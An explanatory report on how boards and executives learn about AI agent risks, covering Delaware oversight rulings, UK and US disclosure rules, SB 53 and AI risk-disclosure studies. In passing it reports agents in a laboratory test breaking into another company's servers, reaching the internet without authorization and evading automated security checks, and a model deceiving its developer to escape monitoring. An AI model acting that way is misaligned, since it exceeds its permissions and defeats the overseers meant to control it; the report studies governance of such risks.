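SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. In 2020 it discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which affected up to 18,000 customers. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022) describes how little the directors had heard about security. One committee received a single briefing, in February 2019, and never held the follow-up tentatively scheduled for January 2020. The full board didn't discuss security for more than two years. Yet a security specialist had complained to executives in 2017 and resigned, and the company had used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019.

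The court still dismissed the claim. SolarWinds was the victim of a crime and hadn't broken any law on how to protect its systems, and one briefing to one committee counted as a minimal reporting system. The specialist's complaints didn't help the shareholders, partly because the complaints were too old and partly because nobody alleged that the board knew of them. The court reasoned that a board can't have responded in bad faith to a warning it didn't know about.

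Executives have an oversight duty too. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery ruled, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own area and report serious warnings upward. This is the closest Delaware law comes to a duty of escalation. It would cover the appliance seller's security head if that person is senior enough to count as an officer, but it would not cover the engineer.

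The duty is hard for shareholders to enforce because a claim against an officer also belongs to the company. In the second Boeing case, the claims against 13 officers failed along with those against the directors because the board was still fit to decide whether to sue. An officer who hides something from the board will therefore often be held to account only if the board finds out.

### When an agent causes serious harm

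If the appliance seller's agent paid out $2 million in excessive refunds over a weekend, the directors would almost certainly win in a Delaware court, even though they had never heard that the refund limit existed only in the agent's instructions. Refunding customers too much is legal, so this is a business risk.

A laboratory whose agents break into another company's servers would be in a weaker legal position than SolarWinds was. The judge in that case doubted that crimes by outsiders were connected closely enough to the board, but here the intruder would be the laboratory's own system. The parties would still dispute whether the laboratory itself had broken a law, since computer-crime laws usually require intent and nobody may have intended the break-in. But the laboratory might also have broken rules such as SB 53's requirements on safety frameworks and incident reports, and a court could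 treat those rules as central to its business.

| Fact in dispute | Better for the shareholders | Better for the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Was anything illegal? | The company broke a law on safety, privacy or reporting | The company only lost money |
| How central was the risk? | The company's main business is building or selling agents | The agent was a minor tool |
| Who decided what the board heard? | Managers, case by case | A rule required regular reports |
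| What had the directors read? | A specific warning about the same kind of harm | A general risk rating with a plan attached |
| What did they do about it? | The minutes show no response | They asked questions and followed up, even if the remedy failed |

The fourth row would often decide the case. "Agents sometimes exceed their permissions; management is addressing this" would probably be a yellow flag. "Agents used an unauthorized route to the internet last week, and the test is still running" is much closer to a red flag. A manager who softens a report to the board can therefore change the directors' legal position as well as their understanding.

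Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn them about missing monitoring. Unless someone forwarded those emails to the board, they would matter more in a claim against the executives than in one against the board. Shareholders suing the executives would still have to show bad faith, and a court might see the decision to keep testing on schedule as an ordinary business judgment.

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Shareholders have filed related claims in federal courts on the West Coast, mostly about how companies obtained their training data. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) covers an April suit against Adobe's directors and officers. A similar suit against Microsoft's leaders followed in June,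 and a November suit accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags on copyright and biometric data, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

None of these three is mainly about what an agent did. The Microsoft complaint even alleges that the board "received regular reports" on AI strategy and approved the key decisions, according to The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit, Silent AI, and D&O Exposure* (2026). Shareholders have reason to choose cases where they can say the directors knew, because bad faith is easier to allege there. We will therefore probably learn little from court cases about boards that heard nothing.

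### Making a named manager responsible

Under Britain's Senior Managers regime for financial firms, which began with banks in 2016, people in the most senior jobs need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish that manager for not taking the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator doesn't have to prove bad faith, and a manager can be at fault for failing to ask questions.

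In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The regulator found that he had relied on a supplier's assurance of readiness without adequately checking it. An executive could make the same mistake by accepting a vendor's claims about an AI agent without checking them.

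Regulators have fined very few senior managers under the regime, and it covers only financial firms, so it wouldn't apply to an appliance seller. It also gives little guidance on how much a manager must understand about AI. Since 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority has expected many banks to make a senior manager responsible for the risks of their models, including AI models. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee asked the other main regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance senior managers need before they use AI.

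Singapore's financial regulator proposed guidelines in November 2025 that cover AI agents. Under the draft, boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. An inventory requirement is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about what is worth reporting.

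### How OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT

Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. She said on a podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance and that it "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

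Bret Taylor, who had since become the board's chair, said the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the old board's decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection.

OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview. Developers could already use the type of model behind it, and few people at OpenAI expected it to become so popular. A reasonable chief executive might have thought the launch too small for the board. But Blue Bell also let management decide which facts were important enough to report. A short rule requiring management to notify the board of any public release would have covered ChatGPT without anyone having to predict its popularity.

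In 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey described in *The Wall Street Journal* a case in which a director did ask. Altman had told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the documents, she found approval for only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and that a director found out because an employee mentioned it in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

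### What the laboratories' oversight bodies may see

Two kinds of body now oversee safety at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they have different powers.

A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI and appoints its directors. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation's board. Under terms the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted in October 2025, the committee can order safeguards and halt a release, even one that meets the company's own criteria. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. The chair may attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information the company's directors receive.

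The committee has a strong power but a weaker right to information. It can see the papers of the company's board, but these won't include anything management hasn't told the board. It also receives briefings on safety tests before major releases. It would help to give the committee the right to see incident records at any time and to question any employee with no executive present.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove directors, up to a majority of the board, but they can't stop a release. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it said the trustees would receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company, and its earlier safety policy gave them the same test reports as the board. Appointing directors is a slow way to respond to a warning about a particular agent. It may matter more over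 several years, because executives know who chose the directors they report to. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

### Do the usual remedies work?

**Directors with technical expertise.** In 2019, researchers at MIT reported that large American companies whose boards had at least three directors with digital experience grew revenue 38% faster than others. Having only one made little difference. But fast-growing companies may attract such directors, and revenue is a poor measure of whether a board hears bad news. Boeing's safety committee had plenty of expertise and still didn't learn about the missing records. Expertise mainly helps directors understand answers and ask better follow-up questions.

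BCG's *The CEO’s Guide to Closing the AI-Knowledge Gap with Your Board* (2026) advises chief executives to teach the board about AI themselves rather than leave this to technology leaders or outside experts. This might help directors understand the company's strategy, but it is bad advice for oversight because it makes the board depend even more on the person it supervises.

A dedicated committee has time that the full board lacks. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found in 2013 that large American banks with stronger and more independent risk management, including active and experienced risk committees, had a lower risk of extreme losses during the financial crisis. Cautious banks may also be more likely to set up good committees, so this doesn't prove that the committees caused the difference. Boeing's committee met within a day of the door-plug accident and some of its members soon took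 part in a factory inspection, though it might have learned more from such an inspection before the accident.

The hallway conversation at OpenAI suggests that a board can learn more from a few minutes with the right employee than from a long meeting, but it shouldn't rely on chance encounters. The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to meet regularly with internal auditors without management present. A board could do the same with the engineers who test the company's most powerful agents, and ask what they would fix if the launch date didn't matter. One engineer may exaggerate or misunderstand, so the directors should then hear from the responsible manager. They should also meet with testers routinely, because an engineer who gets a private meeting only when something is wrong will look like an informer.

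There is good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an outside evaluator. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that independent payment alone would be enough.

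American law requires a public company's audit committee to hire, pay and supervise the firm that audits its accounts. A laboratory's board could hire, pay and supervise safety evaluators in the same way, and receive their full report at the same time as management. The evaluators would still need logs that management controls, so they should tell the board about anything they asked for and didn't get.

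Some directors also use AI to question management. In *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), an administrator of board meetings says one director has begun asking questions they never would have asked before. This may prepare directors better. But a tool that reads only the board papers couldn't have revealed the missing refund limit to the appliance seller's directors, though it might have suggested asking what enforces the limit.

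### Does the law reward not being told?

The SolarWinds ruling seems to give directors a reason to avoid bad news, because a specific warning can make them liable only if they know about it. The same is true of the second Boeing ruling, in which Zurn left out employees' accounts of retaliation because the shareholders hadn't alleged either that the board knew about them or that it had acted in bad faith by not having a system that would have informed it.

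Ignorance protects directors only if they have tried to set up a reporting system. Blue Bell's directors had to stand trial because they had apparently made no arrangement to hear regularly about food safety. The court took the same view in September 2025 in a case about Teligent, a drug company, holding that a board falls below the minimum if it lets managers decide whether and when to report on compliance, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia board’s idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, goes further and argues that a board would commit a breach just by failing to ask its chief executive about his conduct. Under the decisions so far, that would be true only if the directors knew they had a duty to ask.

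Directors who hear a warning and respond to it also face little legal risk, because Delaware courts don't punish a sincere response that fails. They risk liability when they hear something serious and do nothing. Directors willing to act should therefore want to be told, since the law gives a reason to avoid bad news mainly to those who would rather not act on it.

The law may have a worse effect on how managers write their reports. Boeing's directors avoided liability partly because nearly every problem they read about came with a plan. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm represented Boeing, recommends clear escalation channels and detailed records of follow-up. This advice is sensible, but a company's lawyers could also conclude that no problem should reach the board without a reassuring plan attached,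 and directors who read hundreds of such plans may stop asking which ones are working.

Personal liability is also a weak incentive because insurers usually pay, as they did for the $237.5 million Boeing settlement. Some insurers have developed exclusions for AI claims, but competition currently makes these hard to impose, according to The D&O Diary. If exclusions become common, directors will have more reason to ask about agents, and perhaps also to keep the answers out of the minutes.

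A board can remove most of the temptation to leave it uninformed by deciding in advance what it must be told, such as the test results of any agent that can move money without an enforced limit. Managers and directors would then not have to decide whether the board should know the results after they came in.

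## What must companies disclose, and does disclosure inform their own leaders?

A board can decide what managers must tell it, but the law also sets some of these requirements. A company that must publish a fact has to learn it first. Someone collects the information, someone else usually checks it, and a senior person approves it, because a false statement can lead to a lawsuit or a fine. A rule meant to inform investors or regulators may therefore also inform the company's own leaders.

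The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires listed companies to have "disclosure controls and procedures". Through these, top executives must receive any information that the company has to disclose in time to decide what to publish. The chief executive and the finance chief must also personally certify each annual and quarterly report. These rules amount to a legal duty to escalate information to a company's leaders, but only information that the company has to disclose.

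In 2021 the SEC enforced this rule against First American Financial, a title insurer. Two years earlier, a journalist had told the company that a flaw in one of its applications exposed more than 800 million document images. Executives made public statements about the flaw without knowing that their security staff had found it months before and hadn't fixed it on time. The SEC penalized the company $487,616 for failing to keep its executives informed, a very small amount for a company with billions of dollars in annual revenue.

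How much leaders learn depends on what the company must publish. Suppose the appliance seller had to publish the number of its agents that can pay customers without an enforced limit. Someone would have to ask the engineer, and the executive who signed the figure would learn that such agents exist. If the company only had to describe its AI risks, a lawyer could write the description without asking the engineer.

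### Did UK companies learn from reporting their emissions?

Few researchers have measured what a company's own leaders learn from disclosure rules, but one climate rule offers a partial test. Since 2013, UK companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The board must approve the report, an auditor reviews it, and directors who are reckless about compliance face fines.

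Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared these UK companies with listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. They used emissions data from individual sites, such as power plants and steel mills, because the EU's carbon market required companies to measure these emissions consistently before and after the new rule. The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their emissions also fell by about 10% relative to sales, so they hadn't simply produced less.

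The rule probably reduced emissions, but the size of the cut is uncertain. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, put the cut at 14% to 18% and found that production costs rose by 9%. In the published version, the cut was about half as large and the rise in costs was no longer statistically significant. UK power producers also faced extra charges on emissions during these years, and the same law introduced other environmental reporting.

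The study is weaker evidence that boards learned anything new. The figures for each site were already public, and more than two-thirds of the companies already reported emissions voluntarily to the Carbon Disclosure Project. The new rule mainly spared readers the work of adding up the figures. Downar and colleagues think the rule worked as a "pillory", meaning that companies expected customers, employees and investors to hold the published total against them.

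One of their results supports this. Companies with many sites in several countries and industries cut emissions less than simpler companies did. If boards had acted because they were seeing a total for the first time, these companies should have learned the most and cut the most. This is weak evidence, because complex companies may also find it harder to cut emissions. The paper's most direct evidence about boards is a 2010 survey by PwC and the Carbon Disclosure Project. It found that voluntary reporting had made directors more aware of emissions, but both organizations had an interest in that answer.

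The emissions rule therefore seems to have helped more with facts that were *not acted on* than with facts that were *not observed*. Leaders might learn more from a rule about AI agents, since many companies don't have a complete list of their agents, but that rule would be harder to write. Companies can express all their greenhouse gases in tonnes of carbon dioxide, using accepted methods that outsiders can check. No such unit exists for what an agent might do, and two companies could count their agents differently.

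### What do companies say about AI risks?

Two studies published in October 2026 measured how much companies disclose about AI risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, covers the world's largest listed companies. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) covers nearly all listed companies incorporated in the UK.

| | Saeri and colleagues | Jaworski and Sutton |
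|---|---|---|
| Companies | The 100 largest in the world, plus 100 drawn at random from the next 900 | 1,362 UK listed companies |
| Documents | 539, including annual reports, policies and statements of AI principles | 9,821 annual reports from 2020 to early 2026 |
| Method | A language model labeled passages; a person reviewed the result for each company and risk | A language model labeled passages; one person's labels for 474 passages served as a check |
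| Mentioned at least one AI risk | 68% of the top 100; an estimated 38% of the top 1,000 | 41.2% of reports published in 2025 |

Saeri and colleagues looked for 24 kinds of AI risk. An estimated 62% (±8 points) of the top 1,000 companies acknowledged none of them. Among the top 100, 41 companies acknowledged discrimination by AI and 35 acknowledged AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks. Far fewer acknowledged the risks most closely related to agents. Two acknowledged that AI might act against its users' or designers' goals, and one acknowledged risks from agents interacting with each other.

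These findings depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, which people often disagree about. When several people labeled the same passages, they agreed with the language model more than with one another. The researchers emailed 173 companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 replied.

The sample also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was listed on a stock exchange when the researchers drew it. They also excluded model cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and how it was tested. Only two of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100 acknowledged that AI might pursue the wrong goals, but some of the others may discuss that risk in their model cards. The researchers collected most of the documents before the Hugging Face break-in, so companies may say more about agents now.

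In the UK, the share of annual reports that mention AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Jaworski and Sutton also rated how informative each passage was. The lowest rating, boilerplate, was for risk statements so general that they could appear unchanged in almost any company's report. Their example is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". A moderate passage names a particular kind of risk, such as new regulation, but not how it might cause harm or what the company is doing about it. A substantive passage describes a specific way the risk could cause harm and concrete measures to address it, such as spending £5 million to bring three systems into line with EU law by a set date.

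Only 67 reports in 2025, or 4.3% of the total, were rated substantive. The share that said anything specific is probably higher, because each report received the rating that most of its passages had. A report with one substantive passage and two moderate ones was rated moderate. The ratings are also approximate, since even a careful reader may struggle to tell a moderate passage from a substantive one. The language model was better at the simpler task of finding AI risks. It found 97% of the risk passages in the test set, and 82% of the passages it flagged did describe AI risks. But that test used only reports that large companies published in 2023 and 2024.

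Smaller companies were far less likely to disclose AI risk. In 2025, 57.8% of reports on the London Stock Exchange's main market did so, compared with 6.4% on AIM, its market for smaller companies. Lower use of AI explains only part of this gap. Among reports that mentioned AI, about 75% on the main market discussed it as a risk, compared with 17% on AIM. AIM companies must also describe their main risks, but they don't have to follow the UK's governance code for larger companies. That might contribute to the gap, as might their smaller legal and compliance departments.

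Almost no company reported harm that AI had already caused. The language model flagged such harm in seven of the 9,821 reports, but when the researchers read those passages, they found real incidents in only four.

### Why silence doesn't prove ignorance

The boards of the other companies may still have known of incidents. In IBM's survey of executives in Europe and the Middle East, 80% said that an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. The two groups of companies are different, and many of the incidents in IBM's survey were probably too small for an annual report. Still, a gap this large strongly suggests that leaders hear about far more incidents than their companies publish.

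Leaders can also know about a serious problem and decide to keep quiet. In 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, could have exposed the private data of up to 500,000 people. Its legal and policy staff wrote a memo warning senior executives that disclosure would probably attract regulators. Google didn't disclose the bug until *The Wall Street Journal* reported it that October. An outsider reading only Google's published reports could have thought its executives didn't know.

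A company may have better reasons for silence. Its agents may be too minor to matter to investors, or describing a weakness could help an attacker. Saeri and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell a company that manages its risks well but quietly from one that doesn't manage them at all.

When a company publishes nothing specific about a serious weakness in its agents, outsiders learn little about whether its board knows of the weakness. Suppose that half of the boards of companies with such a weakness know about it, and that 90% of the companies with informed boards publish nothing specific, compared with 98% of the others. Silence would then raise the probability that a board is uninformed only from 50% to 52%. A specific disclosure would be much stronger evidence, raising the probability that the board knew from 50% to 83%.

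Even a specific disclosure doesn't prove that directors understand the risk, since a specialist may have written the passage and the board may have approved it as part of a 200-page document in one meeting. Saeri and colleagues found a related gap between disclosure and understanding. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described measures to reduce AI risks but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described measures without acknowledging any risk.

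### Which rules cover developers, and which cover users?

Most laws specific to advanced AI cover the companies that develop it. Companies that only use agents mainly have to follow older rules about business risks.

| Rules | Main duty | Developers or users of agents? | Do they reach models used only internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | Disclose material risks and material cyber incidents | Both, if listed | Yes, if the matter is material |
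| UK annual report rules | Describe the company's main risks | Both | Yes, if the risk is important enough |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | Developers of the most powerful models | Yes, but much of the information stays confidential |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | At least for incident reports |
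| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | Large developers | Depends on what the auditors examine |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful models | Assess serious risks; report serious incidents | Developers | Mostly not |

US securities rules require listed companies to describe the material risks they face, whether or not a rule mentions the particular subject. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) makes this point about climate change, and the same general duty covers AI. The appliance seller's expected losses of $4,500 a month from its agent would almost certainly be immaterial for a company of its size. If the company isn't listed, these rules don't apply.

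The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules require a listed company to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to make that decision without unreasonable delay. The company must also describe each year how its board learns about cyber risks. A company with no such process would have to create one or make the embarrassing disclosure that it has none. These rules could apply if an agent leaked customers' data, but they usually wouldn't if an agent made poor decisions within its permissions.

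The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted 14 to two, with two abstentions, to recommend something similar for AI, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). The recommendation would have required companies to say what they mean by AI and how, if at all, their boards oversee its use. They would also have had to report how they use AI and any material effects on their operations and customers, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025). These requirements would have covered companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. The disclosure about oversight could also have been useful inside companies, because directors would have had to approve it.

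The vote doesn't bind the SEC, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, rejected the proposal the same day. He said existing rules already require companies to report on AI when it is material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). In a later speech, quoted in Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*, he added that "disclosure 'checklists' are no substitute for materiality-based transparency". But executives can't judge whether a risk is material unless they know about it. If nobody has told them that an agent has no enforced limits, they may sincerely conclude that there is nothing to disclose.

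Besides protecting staff who report dangers, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must explain how they review their risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and they must publish summaries of those assessments when they release a new model. The law doesn't specify which executive or director must approve any of this.

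Large developers must tell California more than they tell the public about models they use internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. An earlier draft would have made these assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the California Assembly. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A confidential summary can still inform the company's own leaders if one of them has to approve it. It isn't clear whether testing a model, as OpenAI was doing before the break-in, counts as using it internally.

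Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
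- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

The first three probably don't cover the Hugging Face break-in, since there are no known injuries and no known damage close to $1 billion. The fourth might, because METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks, and a hacking test isn't necessarily designed to elicit deception of the developer. But the forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in late May would hardly have qualified. A duty that applies only after serious harm or deception can't do much to give leaders early warning.

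Disclosure deadlines also depend on whose knowledge counts. Under the SEC's cyber rule, the four days begin when the company decides that an incident is material, so a warning that never reaches the people who make that decision may not start them. Under SB 53, the period begins when the developer discovers the incident. If a court decided that discovery by any engineer counts as discovery by the company, laboratories would have a strong reason to make engineers report quickly, but if only executives' knowledge counted, slow escalation would give the company more time.

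**New York and Illinois.** The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies part of its statement of purpose from SB 53 almost word for word. It also uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue, but covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, rather than the 15 days under SB 53, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). IRMI notes that their reports must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. To meet the three-day deadline, a laboratory will need to decide in advance who must hear about an incident.

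Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. A company can write a framework without learning much about its own practices, but an auditor can ask for test results and incident records and compare them with what the company has published. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that the accuracy of such audits may depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

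The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. Developers that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

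These duties might not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that they apply once a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI says it never did so with this one. According to the Act's introductory text, the duties also shouldn't apply to a model used for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A laboratory could argue that an agent in testing meets that description, though this would be harder to argue once the agent had broken into another company's servers.

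EU rules will require companies that use AI in high-risk areas, such as hiring and credit, to monitor it and report serious incidents, but the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027 or later. Saeri and colleagues add that EU financial companies must already report major computer incidents, which would include some agent failures, to their regulators. If the appliance seller were in Germany, it would have to tell customers that they were dealing with an AI, but it would not have to report what the refund agent can do.

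### Does disclosure breed boilerplate?

The SEC's leaders have a reasonable objection to further rules. They think companies' lists of risks have become too long and defensive, according to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). American law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over failed forecasts if the forecasts came with meaningful warnings, so lawyers add a warning for everything that might go wrong.

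The British figures support part of the objection. The number of reports that mention AI risk has grown quickly, but the share of them rated substantive has stayed at about 10% since 2023. Under official UK guidance, companies should already describe risks specific to them, so guidance alone evidently isn't enough. However, Jaworski and Sutton rated only about 11% of the reports that discussed AI risk as boilerplate. Nearly 79% were moderate, so most companies had at least identified a kind of risk. Companies were more specific about how they use AI, with about a third of those reports rated substantive, so they can evidently be concrete when the subject makes them look good.

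Jaworski and Sutton suggest that the passages may be vague because an annual report is a poor place for detail, because the company wants to reassure regulators without saying much, or because its lawyers fear a lawsuit. In these cases, the company's leaders may know more than they publish. Another possible reason is that the board lacks the processes or data to say anything specific. Both kinds of company publish the same vague text, so a law that demands more detail would inform leaders at some companies and only expose others to lawsuits.

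Legal caution can do more damage inside a company than an uninformative annual report. If a written warning might force the company to disclose a problem, lawyers may advise staff to discuss it by telephone, which leaves no record for the next executive who asks about it. Confidential reports to a regulator reduce this danger because competitors and most litigants can't read them, but neither can investors or researchers.

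Vague warnings can still expose a company to lawsuits. In its 2018 quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed, although executives already knew about the Google+ bug. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let part of the case proceed, reasoning that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. A lawyer who knows this case has a reason to ask the engineers whether a risk in the draft has already caused an incident.

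Atkins and Jim Moloney, who runs the SEC division that reviews companies' filings, have suggested a standard list of common risks or more protection from lawsuits. A standard list would shorten annual reports, but it could remove what little internal work the current rules require, because a company could refer to the list without asking its staff anything. More protection from lawsuits seems more promising if it covers only specific and honest statements, because it would then reward companies for finding out the facts.

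Saeri and colleagues propose another approach, in which companies would name the AI risks they face and state which measures address each one. All large companies would report on a few common risks, plus others that depend on their industry and on whether they develop or use AI. Voluntary reporting doesn't achieve this yet. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme, 24 organizations submitted reports in the first round. The scheme's second version, from May 2026, asks about agents, but a company can still complete its report without naming any risk it faces.

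Linking each risk to the measure against it would have helped the appliance seller. The disclosure would have said that customers might talk the agent into excessive refunds, and that the measure against this was a sentence in the agent's instructions. Any executive could read an entry that short, and it would be awkward to sign. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did, according to The Next Web. Outside researchers could learn a lot from these records, but the company's own leaders might learn very little, because a company could publish thousands of pages without any executive reading them.

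For financial years beginning in 2026 or later, the UK governance code asks boards to declare whether their company's most important internal controls were effective. The rule doesn't mention AI and doesn't cover AIM companies. But directors of a large retailer or bank whose agents can move significant amounts of money would have trouble making that declaration without asking what limits those agents and who has tested the limits. The first declarations for full years will appear in 2027, so researchers could compare what boards knew about their agents before and after having to make a declaration.

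## How does the gap change the risks that organizations accept?

Directors who declare that their company's controls work rely on someone's earlier judgment that the remaining risk was small enough to accept. If that person misunderstood what an agent could do, the company is taking a different risk from the one it accepted.

US government agencies have one of the more formal procedures for accepting risk. Under guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a senior official must sign an authorization before an agency runs a computer system. The official receives a description of the safeguards, an assessor's findings and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. Other people can prepare the case, but the official must accept the risk personally. The authorization has an end date, often three years away, or lasts only while staff keep monitoring the system.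 A break-in or a significant change can reopen the decision sooner.

A company could ask for the same things before it gives an agent more autonomy, but a three-year authorization would be far too long. At the pace METR has measured, the tasks that leading agents can complete would become about 360 times longer before the authorization expired.

### One word, two probabilities

A hypothetical distributor of car parts uses an agent to order stock, and a team of buyers approves every order. Dropping the approvals would save $2 million a year. A serious failure, such as a run of huge orders that the company can't cancel, would cost $50 million. If *p* is the chance that dropping the approvals leads to such a failure within a year, the company breaks even when

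*p* × $50 million = $2 million

so *p* is 4%. The engineers put the chance at 10%, assuming that the buyers would catch nearly every such failure. On the company's risk form they tick "moderate", because the form has no space for a number. The executive who decides has seen "moderate" on dozens of forms, can't remember any of those projects ending in disaster, and takes it to mean about 1%.

| | Engineers' estimate | Executive's reading |
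|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious failure in a year | 10% | 1% |
| Expected loss | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Saving | $2 million | $2 million |
| Average result of dropping approvals | Lose $3 million a year | Gain $1.5 million a year |

The executive stops requiring approvals. Nobody has lied, and the form records that a person with full authority accepted a moderate risk. But the warning reached the executive without the number that would have reversed the decision.

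People do misread words by this much. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

A company-wide limit on risk wouldn't have caught the mistake, because the executive believed the agent was well within it. *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%* (최, 2026) reports that 33% of executives in IBM's September survey would postpone adoption until their governance was ready, while 56% would carry on within set limits. Those limits help the second group only if their risk estimates are roughly right.

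The engineers could be wrong too. An executive who thought 1% and 10% equally likely should keep the approvals, since the average, 5.5%, is above the break-even. But a test that showed which figure was right would be worth up to $750,000 in the first year, because there is a 50% chance that it would let the company drop the approvals and save $1.5 million after allowing for the risk.

Averages also understate the danger to a company that couldn't survive losing $50 million. If the chance of a serious failure is 10% a year, the chance of at least one in five years is 41%. Such a company should require a chance of failure well below 4%.

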